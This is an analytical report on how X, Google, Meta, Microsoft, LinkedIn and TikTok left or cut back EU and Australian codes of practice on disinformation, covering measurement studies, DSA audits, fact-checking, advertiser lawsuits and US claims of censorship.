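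In September 2026, more than three years after the withdrawal, the fine was still in dispute. X and Musk had each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and on 24 September the US government applied to intervene on their side. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), theirs is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. The department objects in particular to how the Commission decided who counts as the "provider" of X. The Commission held Musk and his companies jointly liable and referred to the turnover of the whole "economic unit" he controls. If the court accepts that approach, the maximum fine, 6% of turnover, could be far higher than 6% of X's own revenue. The Commission replied the next day that it had a "solid case" and would defend it in court (Cook and Chan, *EU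 vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

### Disinformation on X compared with other platforms

In September 2023 the Commission announced that X had the largest share of false or misleading posts of any major platform (EUbusiness, *Twitter has largest ratio of disinformation posts, says EU*, 2023). The finding came from the TrustLab pilot, *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (Code of Practice on Disinformation, 2023).

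TrustLab's analysts took their search terms from false claims then circulating in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They searched each platform three times over six weeks from newly created accounts, keeping up to five posts per search, and collected 6,155 different posts.

About 43% of the posts the analysts found on Twitter were false or misleading. Facebook came second with 31%, and YouTube had the lowest share, at 8%. In Slovakia, however, Facebook's share was higher than Twitter's, at 50% compared with 44%. False posts on Twitter drew almost twice as many reactions, comments and shares as other posts, but this result came mainly from Spain, and in Poland and Slovakia they drew slightly fewer.

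Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn paid for the study, but Twitter did not. TrustLab says it designed the method and analysed the results without the platforms' input. The funding is a smaller problem than the study's reliance on searches, which turn up far more falsehoods than an ordinary feed.

A group led by the French fact-checking organisation Science Feedback tried to get closer to what people ordinarily see. For Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), the researchers gathered about 2.6 million posts from March and April 2025 on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Half of their search terms were neutral words such as "migrants". From each platform in each country they drew 500 posts at random, giving a post with a million views 100 times the chance of selection of a post with 10,000.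 Professional fact-checkers then classified the posts. The measure, called prevalence, leaves out irrelevant posts and some other categories:

prevalence = false or misleading posts ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

The team repeated the measurement in October 2025 with about 3.3 million posts for Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The table shows the results beside TrustLab's.

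| Platform | TrustLab, 2023 (search results) | Science Feedback, spring 2025 (weighted by views) | Science Feedback, October 2025 (weighted by views) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 11% | 11% |
| Facebook | 31% | 13% | 15% |
| Instagram | 24% | 8% | 8% |
| TikTok | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| LinkedIn | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| YouTube | 8% | 8% | 12% |

The two methods measure different things, so X's lower figures in 2025 are not evidence that the platform improved. They do show that X's ranking depends heavily on the method. By prevalence, X did no worse than Facebook and much better than TikTok, though both had stayed in the code.

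Other results in the second report are less favourable to X. Accounts that repeatedly posted falsehoods on X received about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar following, up from about four times in the spring (nearer five in the first report). X was also the only platform where such accounts were clearly gaining followers faster than credible ones, at about 3.5 times the rate. But YouTube, still a signatory, had an engagement ratio of about eleven.

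The prevalence figures are less certain than they look. Amarasinghe and colleagues reanalysed the spring data to allow for disagreement between fact-checkers and for the choice of search terms. They estimated 9.3% for X (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 13.6%) and 14.0% for Facebook (12.0% to 16.0%). The intervals overlap, and Facebook's is probably too narrow. The choice of search terms was the largest source of uncertainty wherever the researchers could test it, but they had lists of matched terms only for TikTok, YouTube and X.

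### Why the studies cannot show an effect of leaving

Researchers cannot tell whether leaving the code increased disinformation on X, because nobody measured the platform in the same way before and after May 2023. TrustLab's study was the first to take such measurements under the code, and Twitter withdrew while it was under way. Twitter's share barely changed over the study's three rounds (44%, 43% and 42%), but TrustLab warns that six weeks are too short to show a trend.

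An earlier measurement alone would not have shown whether the withdrawal increased disinformation. Musk's takeover, the dismissals and the new moderation policies all came in the seven months before the withdrawal, and any of them could have changed what users saw. They are also more likely causes than the withdrawal, since users notice little change when a platform formally drops promises it has already stopped keeping. The new management's decisions probably led to both the withdrawal and any rise in disinformation. TrustLab recommends using experiments, or comparisons designed to imitate them, to establish causes.

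Similarly, the high prevalence on TikTok, a signatory, does not prove that the code is useless, because no one knows what it would have been if TikTok had not signed. Differences between platforms in format, audience and subject matter could easily be larger than any effect of signing. In the spring data, Amarasinghe and colleagues put uncorrected prevalence across all six platforms at 17.5% for French posts and 5.0% for Spanish ones, although the companies had made the same promises in both countries.

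Leaving the code limited what the public could learn about X. TrustLab's second study, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), examined 18,385 posts in four countries but did not include X. This time Facebook had the worst result. X was not compared with other platforms again until Science Feedback measured it from outside the code. The researchers had requested random samples of posts from X and five other platforms under the DSA, but only LinkedIn supplied one.

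### Removal from the Australian code

In Australia, X lost its place in the disinformation code rather than withdrawing from it. An industry association, the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), runs the voluntary Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation. Unlike the EU code, it lets outsiders complain about a signatory, and a complaints committee can remove a company. The committee's members are independent of both DIGI and the signatories, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2023).

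On 26 September 2023, weeks before a referendum on creating an Indigenous advisory body to parliament, the campaign group Reset Tech Australia noticed that X users could no longer report political misinformation. The group tried to contact X the next day, according to its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, and complained to DIGI in October. X's policy still prohibited some kinds of misleading posts about a referendum, but X had removed the public's means of reporting them.

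On 27 November DIGI announced that the committee had upheld the complaint and revoked X's signatory status. iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"* reported that the finding concerned only the missing reporting tool, not any particular content on the platform. That made the case relatively easy to decide, since anyone could check whether the tool existed without having to rule on the truth of a post. Brookes reported in *Musk shtick* that X had also stopped cooperating with DIGI.

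Removing X from the Australian code was the strongest sanction available to DIGI, but it also released X from its commitments and reporting duties, leaving it in much the same position as in Europe. A company that no longer values its membership loses very little when an industry body removes it. The Australian procedure did produce a public finding that X had broken a specific commitment, whereas in Europe the Commission could criticise Twitter's empty report but had to wait for the company to leave.

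The Australian code continued without X. The country's media regulator, ACMA (2024), described new reporting guidelines that encouraged signatories to explain how they were dealing with AI, and noted that Google, Meta and TikTok had done so. In November 2024 the government abandoned a bill that would have given the regulator power to enforce standards on misinformation. Australia therefore had no equivalent of the DSA's duties on disinformation to apply when a company left the code or was removed from it.

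## How the remaining platforms cut their commitments in 2025

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed in the EU code after Twitter left, but in January 2025 they dropped nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022. The code was due to be formally recognized under the DSA less than six months later, and auditors would then begin to check the companies' commitments.

### What recognition under the DSA changed

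The signatories had asked for recognition themselves. In October 2024 they asked the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, to assess the code, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The four companies signed new subscription documents between 15 and 20 January 2025. The Commission and the Board endorsed the code on 13 February, and recognition took effect on 1 July.

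*Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, by the non-profit Democracy Reporting International, which signed the code in 2023, describes what this meant for a very large platform. Under Article 37 of the DSA, an independent auditor must check every year whether the platform has kept its commitments under a recognised code. If the auditor finds a failure and recommends a remedy, the platform has a month to respond and must tell the Commission what it has done. Under Article 35, taking part in a recognised code counts as one way of reducing a service's risks, so signatories can cite it as evidence of compliance.

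Recognition also gave an unexplained refusal to take part some legal weight under Recital 104 of the DSA. Democracy Reporting International interprets this to mean that a company must show that any substitute for a commitment works at least as well. That may overstate the risk, because a recital helps to interpret a law but does not create duties, and all four companies remained signatories and gave reasons for most of their refusals. The code still does not force a company to work with fact-checkers, as Digital Journal noted when the Commission endorsed it.

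Each promise nevertheless became more expensive than in 2022. Previously, a company that accepted a measure and carried it out badly had faced little more than criticism. From July 2025 it would have to pay an auditor to look for the failure, and its managers would have to deal with the result. A company that declined the measure in January avoided all this and only had to explain its decision in writing. The DSA sets no minimum number of measures, so a company could drop many of them and remain a signatory. Companies in this position would probably keep what they already did well and could prove, and drop what they did badly, could not measure or considered vague.

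### How much the companies cut

Democracy Reporting International compared the 2022 and 2025 subscription documents of 11 services. Each service could subscribe to 132 items, made up of the code's 128 measures and four commitments that have no measures. Total subscriptions fell 31%, from 845 to 581.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | 57% |
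| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | 56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | 53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | 39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | 37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | 25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | 21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | 15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | 14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | 9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | 9% |

The cuts also differed greatly by topic. The next table gives the average number of measures that a service accepted.

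| Topic | 2022 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | 64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | 55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Where advertisements appear | 6.6 | 4.1 | 38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | 33% |
| Manipulation, such as fake accounts | 4.3 | 3.8 | 11% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | 19% |
| Transparency Centre | 14.0 | 12.3 | 12% |
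| Task-force | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5% |
| All topics | 76.8 | 52.8 | 31% |

The overall figure of 31% understates the cuts because it includes monitoring, the Transparency Centre and the Task-force, which are about running the code itself. A company can file reports and attend meetings without doing anything else about disinformation. Excluding these three topics, the average number of measures accepted per service fell from 44.5 to 24.8, or by 44%. More than half of the measures that an average service still accepted in 2025 were about running the code.

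Bans on political advertising explain little of the decline in commitments on other topics. Companies might argue that a platform that no longer sells such advertising has no use for promises about it, but the average still falls 41%, from 35.0 to 20.5, when that topic is also left out.

A few services made most of the cuts in fact-checking and political advertising, the two worst-hit topics. Subscriptions to fact-checking measures fell from 73 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, according to the tables in Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments*. Google's and Microsoft's services dropped all 40 of theirs, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok dropped seven of their 33. In political advertising, Google Advertising and TikTok accounted for 48 of the 58 subscriptions lost.

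### What the count leaves out

Counting commitments gives attending a meeting the same weight as using fact-checks in every EU language. It also includes expired duties. Commitment 39 required a first report in early 2023. LinkedIn and TikTok declined it in 2025 because the date had passed, which counts as a cut, while Google and Meta accepted it again, which counts as a commitment.

The totals are slightly uncertain. Democracy Reporting International's earlier slides give 855 and 586, and LinkedIn's own list has 44 measures, 24 of them about running the code, compared with 47 in the table. The organisation also counts six measures on trustworthiness indicators among TikTok's withdrawals, but TikTok says it never accepted them, and the organisation's own totals support TikTok's account. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall picture.

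A more serious limitation is that the count records a promise as unchanged even when a company weakens it with a reservation. For example, Google (2025) accepted the measures on manipulation on the understanding that "approximate reporting based on readily available data is acceptable". Meta (2025) wrote that it would define the benchmarks and thresholds for its own audit beforehand.

Companies can also drop a commitment but continue the work it covered. Meta declined several advertising measures because it could not supply the required figures, but said it would continue to enforce the policies behind them. LinkedIn dropped all its measures on researchers' access to data, but it was the only platform to give Science Feedback's team the random sample of posts they had requested.

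### Google's explanation

Google wrote that complying with the fact-checking commitments was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for Search and YouTube to reduce the risk of disinformation. The quoted phrase comes from the code's new rule on dropping measures, which added the word "practicable" and so allowed objections about cost and difficulty.

Google did not say which of the three conditions the measures failed to meet, or why. It added that both services offered users "other methods" of judging whether information was accurate, but Democracy Reporting International points out that it named none. The introduction to Google's document describes how Search ranks pages and how YouTube removes videos, which affects what people see but does not help them check a claim. Search had also been displaying fact-checks on a large scale, so it is hard to believe that they were irrelevant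 or impracticable there.

Google's explanation looks like a standard phrase attached to a decision it had made for other reasons. Weatherbed (2025), in *Google rejects EU fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube*, reported that Google had told the EU it would not build fact-checkers' work into Search or YouTube. Google was more open about its concerns over advertising. It declined three measures because their wording "could require" steps it considered unreasonable or ineffective. Google was worried about how someone else, presumably an auditor, might read the text.

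### Microsoft's risk argument and the audit

Microsoft argued mainly that the measures were out of proportion to the risk. Its subsidiary LinkedIn (2025) said that members use their real names in front of colleagues and employers and mostly keep to professional subjects. It said its yearly assessments rated the remaining risks most relevant to disinformation as "Low".

Democracy Reporting International found a different rating in LinkedIn's August 2024 assessment, where the company called election misinformation "likely", its severity "critical" and the overall risk "high". The two ratings may be compatible, because companies often rate a risk both before and after accounting for their safeguards, and "high" may be the rating before. But LinkedIn listed external fact-checkers among those safeguards. If they helped lower the risk, the low remaining risk is a poor reason to drop the commitment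 to work with them.

LinkedIn also said that the commitments on using fact-checks and informing fact-checkers did not apply to it, because it removes disinformation rather than labelling it. This argument is weak because Commitment 31 covers the use of fact-checks in a platform's internal processes as well as on users' screens, so moderators who consult a fact-check before removing a post would qualify. TikTok uses fact-checkers mainly to support its moderators, and it accepted measures under both commitments.

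LinkedIn was the most open about citing the audit as a reason. For some measures on advertising, media literacy and the design of its service, it wrote that it would "abide by the spirit" of the text but could not subscribe because of the audit process. It complained that auditors need fixed limits where the code uses flexible words. Under the DSA, for example, LinkedIn had to turn "without undue delay" into a single deadline, although a natural disaster might excuse a longer delay. It also complained that auditors recorded trivial lapses as failures, creating a "perfection standard".

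Democracy Reporting International considers LinkedIn's argument weak because the code's measures come with specific questions and figures, which should make them easier to audit than the DSA's general duties. A company can report how many people saw a media literacy campaign, for example, which answers part of the objection, but an auditor would still have to decide whether the campaign was good enough. Whether or not the argument holds, it is direct evidence that the prospect of an audit led a company to drop commitments. Meta also declined three measures on tools and design because they overlapped with its fact-checking commitments and created "complexity for an audit".

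LinkedIn cited its risk profile and its practice of removing content, not the audit, as its reasons for leaving the fact-checking chapter. The audit may have influenced that decision too, but the document does not prove it.

### Promises overtaken by law or by a change of business

The platforms had better reasons for some withdrawals. All of them declined Commitment 27, to help create and fund an independent body to vet researchers seeking access to data. The Commission was preparing detailed rules on such access under the DSA, and Google and TikTok said the commitment might conflict or overlap with those rules. Democracy Reporting International regrets the loss because EDMO was already making progress on the body. TikTok had taken part in a pilot, which suggests it had not simply ignored the idea.

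Meta and LinkedIn also declined the commitment to agree on a common definition of political advertising, citing an EU regulation of March 2024 that supplied one. Google, LinkedIn and TikTok argued that most of the code's chapter on political advertising did not apply to platforms that prohibit it.

A platform still has to recognise political advertisements to keep them out, and outsiders have reason to ask how well it does so. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors had got round TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. LinkedIn had a similar ban but kept two measures, one on stating its policy clearly and one related to reporting advertisements that might violate it. Google and TikTok could have done the same. Google's ban had not yet taken effect when it gave up the measures, and it had promised only to stop selling political advertisements before the main rules of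 the new regulation began to apply in October 2025.

TikTok (2025) at least said it would "endeavour" to keep publishing figures on how it enforced its ban. That would preserve much of the useful information, but TikTok can stop publishing them without breaking a commitment.

### Whether dropping a promise was more honest

Formally dropping a promise can be better than leaving it in place and neglecting it. YouTube had done little to keep its fact-checking commitments, so its 2022 subscription document gave a false idea of the service. The 2025 document corrects this and gives critics a written decision and a stated reason to challenge, whereas a company that quietly neglects a promise need not explain anything. Auditors can also spend their time on measures that the company at least intends to carry out.

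This openness did not satisfy the fact-checkers. In its statement of 22 January, the EFCSN (2025) admitted that the companies' performance had always been "shaky at best", but called it "incongruous" that they had accepted the measures while these were voluntary and backed away as the code gained legal force. Later that year, the EFCSN objected that platforms which had ignored commitments for years were now abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. People who hear that Google has signed the EU's disinformation code may well assume that it has promised to work with fact-checkers.

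There is therefore a good case that YouTube's withdrawal was honest, but a weaker one for Google Search and Bing, which were using fact-checks when they gave up the commitments. Their withdrawal ended their duty to report on work they were actually doing, rather than correcting a false impression. Even YouTube deserves less credit, because Google kept the promise on paper for two and a half years and dropped it only when an auditor was about to check.

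### The reports of March 2026

In March 2026 the companies published their first reports since recognition, most of them covering July to December 2025. LinkedIn's report under the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* has no chapter on fact-checking, so it no longer includes the number of posts that fact-checkers reviewed for LinkedIn, which had been falling. Under the advertising measures it had kept, LinkedIn reported that it had restricted no advertisements over misinformation in any country of the European Economic Area. It suggested that this was because its advertisements are expensive and mostly aimed at other businesses. That may be right, but poor detection could equally explain the zero.

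Microsoft (2026) stated that Bing still worked with "trusted fact checkers" and still brought fact-checks into its results through a shared technical format, even though its commitment to do so had ended. It reported this under the commitment on exchanging information with other platforms. It did not name the fact-checkers or say how many fact-checks Bing had used, so readers cannot judge the scale of the work.

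Microsoft's advertising service had dropped the commitment to regular reporting, according to Democracy Reporting International, but it still filed a report for 2025. Microsoft (2026) stated that it had blocked 512,442 advertisements and 202 web domains worldwide under its misinformation rules. It no longer reported how often people had seen such advertisements, because it now blocked them before anyone could see them.

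Microsoft also estimated how much advertising money it had withheld from the blocked domains. Its figures for the 27 EU countries add up to about €32,000 for the whole year, nearly half of it in Italy. The estimate is rough because Microsoft had consistent data only from 19 August and scaled them up to a full year. If it is even roughly right, refusing to place advertisements on these sites cost the company almost nothing, and may well have cost less than collecting the figures and defending them to an auditor.

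In its notice of 24 March 2026 on the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, the Commission called the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" and mentioned the yearly audit, but gave no audit results. The code had been recognised for less than nine months, so it was too early for an audit covering a full year. Outsiders could see which promises the companies had dropped to avoid an audit, but without results they could not tell whether audits had improved how well the companies carried out the promises they kept.

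By July 2026 EU DisinfoLab (2026), which researches disinformation, argued that the code risked wasting effort needed for enforcing the DSA. It complained that the code had no proper means of dealing with companies that broke their commitments and no definition of success. The audit partly answers the complaint about enforcement, but only for measures that a company has chosen to accept. The complaint about success is harder to answer, because an auditor could confirm that Microsoft blocked 512,442 advertisements without knowing whether these were nearly all of the misleading ones or a small fraction. EU DisinfoLab wants metrics that show whether those who spread disinformation lose reach, revenue and influence.

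### Meta's reservation and Community Notes

Meta kept more of its commitments than Google or Microsoft, but the ones it kept were less secure. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before a new US administration took office, Meta announced that it would close its fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, according to DFRLab's *Meta’s fact-checking pullback will have global consequences* (2025). Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that Meta had also told the teams who rank posts in its apps to stop penalising misinformation. Americans therefore lost both the fact-checkers' labels and the ranking penalties for false posts.

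In its subscription document, signed on 20 January, Meta kept nine of the 11 fact-checking measures it had accepted for Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The two it dropped concerned a shared repository of fact-checks, whose purpose and funding the signatories had never agreed on. But Meta wrote that the chapter described its "current practices" in the EU and that it might change its subscription in light of developments such as Community Notes.

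Under Community Notes, users write short notes that add context to a post. The platform shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. X has used this system for years. It does not require professional staff in every country, and users may trust a note more if people with opposing views have approved it. But reaching agreement takes time, and a false post can spread widely before a note appears.

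The evidence that Community Notes can replace fact-checkers is weak so far. The EFCSN cited a 2024 study that found no evidence of a significant fall in engagement with misleading tweets after Twitter introduced the system. It also cited an investigation by Science Feedback, one of its members, which found that X had taken no visible action on most of the posts that fact-checkers had found false or misleading. The EFCSN represents fact-checkers, so it has a stake in this question, but newer evidence points the same way. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) summarised an analysis by the news site Indicator, which found that notes reached only 3% of flagged posts on Instagram, compared with 20.5% on X. Instagram's system is much newer, so the gap may narrow.

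Notes may still be useful despite these findings. They can also work together with fact-checking, since note writers can cite published fact-checks. Democracy Reporting International argues that notes depend on fact-checkers for accurate context. If that is right, ending payments to fact-checkers would eventually make the notes worse too.

By September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, warned that notes could not replace professional fact-checking there. In Europe, Meta (2026) based its March report on the January 2025 subscription document, so it had apparently not yet used its reservation to drop the fact-checking measures. If Meta does replace its EU fact-checkers with notes, it will need to revise that document, because the measures explicitly involve working with fact-checking organisations.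 The Commission could then ask whether the notes reduce the risk of disinformation as effectively as the programme they replaced.

### TikTok's conditional promise

TikTok accepted eight fact-checking measures "on the condition that other Signatories providing similar services do likewise", saying that a collective approach would make the measures more effective. False videos do move between platforms, but a fact-check that helps TikTok's moderators remove one protects TikTok's users whatever Meta does, so effectiveness alone does not explain the condition. TikTok probably did not want to be the only large platform paying for fact-checking and taking political criticism for it.

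The condition is also vague, because TikTok did not say which services it considered similar or how many had to stay. YouTube is an obvious candidate, and Google had signed its withdrawal from the fact-checking chapter on 15 January, two days before TikTok signed. On a strict reading, the condition had already failed. TikTok accepted the measures anyway, which suggests that it mainly had Facebook and Instagram in mind, or that it wanted an excuse to leave later.

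TikTok (2026) still described itself as a signatory in its March report. Of the 11 services that Democracy Reporting International examined, only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had kept any fact-checking measures in January 2025. If Meta gives up its measures, TikTok can invoke the condition it placed on its own. If it does, none of the 11 would be committed to working with fact-checkers.

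## When membership became a political and legal risk

Even when a company spends little to keep its promises under a code, its membership may lead opponents to sue it, demand its internal emails or accuse it of censorship.

### The advertisers' alliance

The clearest example is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). Members of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), including Mars, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, founded it in 2019, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*. GARM dealt with "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from content that could embarrass the advertiser.

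X sued the WFA and several advertisers on 6 August 2024, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a "massive advertiser boycott" (MediaPost, *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*). X had rejoined GARM only a month earlier (MediaPost, *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*). Two days after X sued, GARM announced that it would stop work because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

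Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit against advertisers on 26 March 2026 because X had not shown any harm under antitrust law (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). Antitrust law protects competition, so losing customers is not enough. The judge wrote that X's only stated harm was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm of one defendant. X had not alleged that the advertisers meant to help one of its rivals or had tried to stop other companies from advertising on X.

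X appealed, then settled with the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) in July 2026. In *WFA and X settle over GARM litigation* (2026), the WFA promises not to "form or restart GARM or a similar initiative", although it had won the only ruling so far. The appeal against the individual advertisers seems to have continued, since Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, urged the appeals court in August to reverse the ruling. Yun argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly, the company they bargain with suffers the harm directly, whether or not a rival gains. If the court agrees, shared advertising standards will become riskier.

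The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, accused the six largest advertising agencies of colluding to impose common brand-safety rules. Omnicom and IPG accepted an order in September 2025 as part of their merger. The FTC brought its case against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu in April 2026, and Havas settled later. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*, so no trial has tested the FTC's claim. The order against Havas bans agreements on common standards but appears to leave the agency free to set its own.

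An agreement between competitors therefore carries a legal risk that a company's own policy does not. The risk is probably smaller under the EU disinformation code, because each platform chooses its own measures and none agrees to withhold business from a third party. No platform in these cases was accused of breaking the law by signing the code.

### The argument that the codes were coerced

The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives has made the most detailed case against the European codes. Starting on 26 February 2025, it subpoenaed documents from ten technology companies. It published a first report on the DSA that July and a longer one, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, in February 2026.

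The second report argues that platforms joined the codes because they expected a law with heavy penalties and found it safest to comply early. TikTok's notes of an April 2021 meeting record Věra Jourová's staff calling the disinformation code "a bridge to legislation". On the day the signatories presented the rewritten code in June 2022, the Commission tweeted that the DSA would back it up and that non-compliant companies faced fines of up to 6% of turnover. In September 2024 a senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, told signatories that a refusal to join "could be taken into account" when the Commission judged whether a platform was obeying the DSA.

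The committee objects even more strongly to what officials did with this influence. It counts more than 90 meetings of the code's working groups between late 2022 and 2024, at which Commission staff could ask platforms about legal posts. The group on crises alone met about 30 times, and its agendas listed "policy changes" against disinformation as a topic for platforms to describe. Large platforms mostly apply one set of content rules worldwide, so the committee argues that European requests also restrict what Americans can say to each other.

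The best-known example, which comes from outside the code, is a letter Thierry Breton sent Elon Musk in August 2024, before Musk's live interview with Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. Breton warned that harmful content could spill over into the EU and that he would "make full use" of his legal powers. The Commission reportedly said it had not approved the letter.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, similarly says that regulators use the threat of huge fines to coerce American services into restrictive policies. The think tank MCC Brussels also wrote that the committee had exposed "the myth of 'voluntary' cooperation".

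Part of this case can be made without secret documents, because the Commission said openly in 2018 that it might legislate if the platforms did too little. The usual defence of such threats is that governments often make them, and that a company that signs to avoid a law is still making a choice. This defence is weaker for disinformation, because most disinformation is legal. If officials can persuade platforms to suppress speech that a parliament could not prohibit, they avoid both the debate and the court challenge that a ban would bring.

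### What the published documents show

The committee's most quoted evidence is a June 2023 email in which a Google employee wrote that "we don't really have a choice". The email was about a single new working group on generative AI, within a code that Google had signed years earlier and Twitter had left in May 2023. The report's summary nonetheless presents it as evidence that companies had no choice about joining the voluntary initiatives in general.

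Another message in the same exchange is better evidence for the critics. A Google employee wrote that the groups set their agendas "under (strong) impetus from the EU Commission", which pressed hard for its own position when it disagreed with the companies. The code's rule that the Task-force decides by consensus may therefore have protected companies less than its text suggests.

The agendas show officials asking platforms what they had changed, without directing them to make changes. The committee infers pressure from these questions, which it says were "implicitly encouraging" more censorship. That is plausible, because few companies would ignore a hint from the body about to regulate them, but an agenda alone can't show that a platform changed a rule because officials asked about it.

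Commission staff went further in December 2022, when they used their contacts with the code's signatories to ask YouTube, Twitter and TikTok to check an American documentary about vaccines and reply "in writing". YouTube answered that it had removed the film. YouTube may have applied a rule it already had, as it would after a complaint from an ordinary user, but the Commission, unlike an ordinary user, can fine YouTube.

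The committee's larger numbers are less convincing. It links Jourová's speech at a November 2022 conference to YouTube's removal of more than 80,000 videos and 9,000 channels over the war in Ukraine. YouTube's reply is dated 28 November, so it had probably removed many of them before the speech. The committee also published a 2024 TikTok document stating that changes to its worldwide guidelines were "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". This is good evidence that European rules can affect users elsewhere, but TikTok would have had to obey that law even if it had left the code.

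Nikolay's warning resembles the passage on refusals in the DSA's preamble. Less than four months later, the platforms dropped nearly a third of their measures but remained signatories, so they evidently did not think every measure was compulsory. The Commission's 2022 tweet is harder to defend because it suggested that platforms could be fined under the DSA for breaking a promise in a code. The DSA has no such fine, and the suggestion gave the Commission's critics one of their best arguments.

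The committee received tens of thousands of pages and chose which to publish, so the selection probably favours its case. The documents still make it hard to describe participation as entirely voluntary, but they give much less support to the claim that officials regularly dictated what platforms removed.

### Replies from the Commission and civil society

The Commission maintains that the DSA applies only within the EU. When the United States barred Breton from entering the country in December 2025, the Commission defended its "sovereign right to regulate economic activity", as the ABA Journal reported. In a March 2026 letter to TikTok, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) complained that the Commission had still not rebutted the committee's evidence. That complaint is overstated, because the Commission had rejected the charge of interfering in elections, according to the Particle.news summary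 *House Judiciary Report Says EU’s DSA Reaches Beyond Europe*, although this general denial does not explain the request about the vaccine film.

Civil society groups and academics mostly dispute the word "censorship". David Kaye, a former UN investigator on freedom of expression, writes in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026): "There is no censorship. There is no complex." He describes European policy as a response to years of online incitement against migrants and minorities. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues in *The US GOP's disinformation on Europe's Digital Rules* (2025) that the committee's first report protects large platforms from responsibility for the content they amplify. Public Knowledge says in *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction* that Congress is ignoring more serious threats to free speech in the United States.

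Kaye and the European Policy Centre wrote before the committee released its second set of documents, so they could not address the Google emails. Their replies are also stronger on the DSA than on the code. The DSA is a law with a published text, and a company can challenge a decision made under it in court, as X has done. But when a platform removes a post after an informal question, the person who wrote it has no official decision to challenge.

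### Visa bans and trade

The US government turned the accusation into policy on 28 May 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions and accused foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and citizens (*Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the policy covers officials who demand that American platforms "adopt global content moderation policies". It did not name the DSA, but Time concluded in *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media 'Censorship'* that the law was a target.

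On 23 December, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred five people from the United States. PBS named them as Breton, Imran Ahmed of the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German organisation HateAid. In a post reproduced by RedState (2025), Rubio said the department was "ready and willing to expand this list". HateAid's leaders called the ban "an act of repression" in a statement to Fortune (2025).

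None of the five ran a platform. The threat falls on the people who monitor platforms, some of whom may need to travel to the United States for work. If it discourages them, the codes will lose some of the outside scrutiny they depend on, even if every company remains a signatory.

The EU's rules also became an issue in trade talks with the United States. According to a Politico report cited by the House committee, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in July 2025 that the rules on content moderation were not up for negotiation. That dispute concerned binding law, so it is weak evidence that signing a voluntary code carried any trade penalty.

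### The Vilnius conference

By October 2026, US pressure had extended to EU DisinfoLab's annual conference in Vilnius, which had 650 participants and included a session on the United States as a source of foreign information manipulation. The State Department asked American embassies to raise concerns and find out whether governments supported that description, according to Daily Baltic's *US pressure prompts Lithuania, Canada and EU service to drop support* (2026), citing Politico.

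Two days before a disinformation conference in Europe opened, Canada and Lithuania asked the organisers to remove their logos. The EU's diplomatic service did the same a day later. Jahangir and Fleck (2026), in *Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics*, reported that tape covered the three logos on the banners. The EU service said it objected to the content of the programme, but its staff still presented their research at the conference. It was unclear whether any of the three had withdrawn money.

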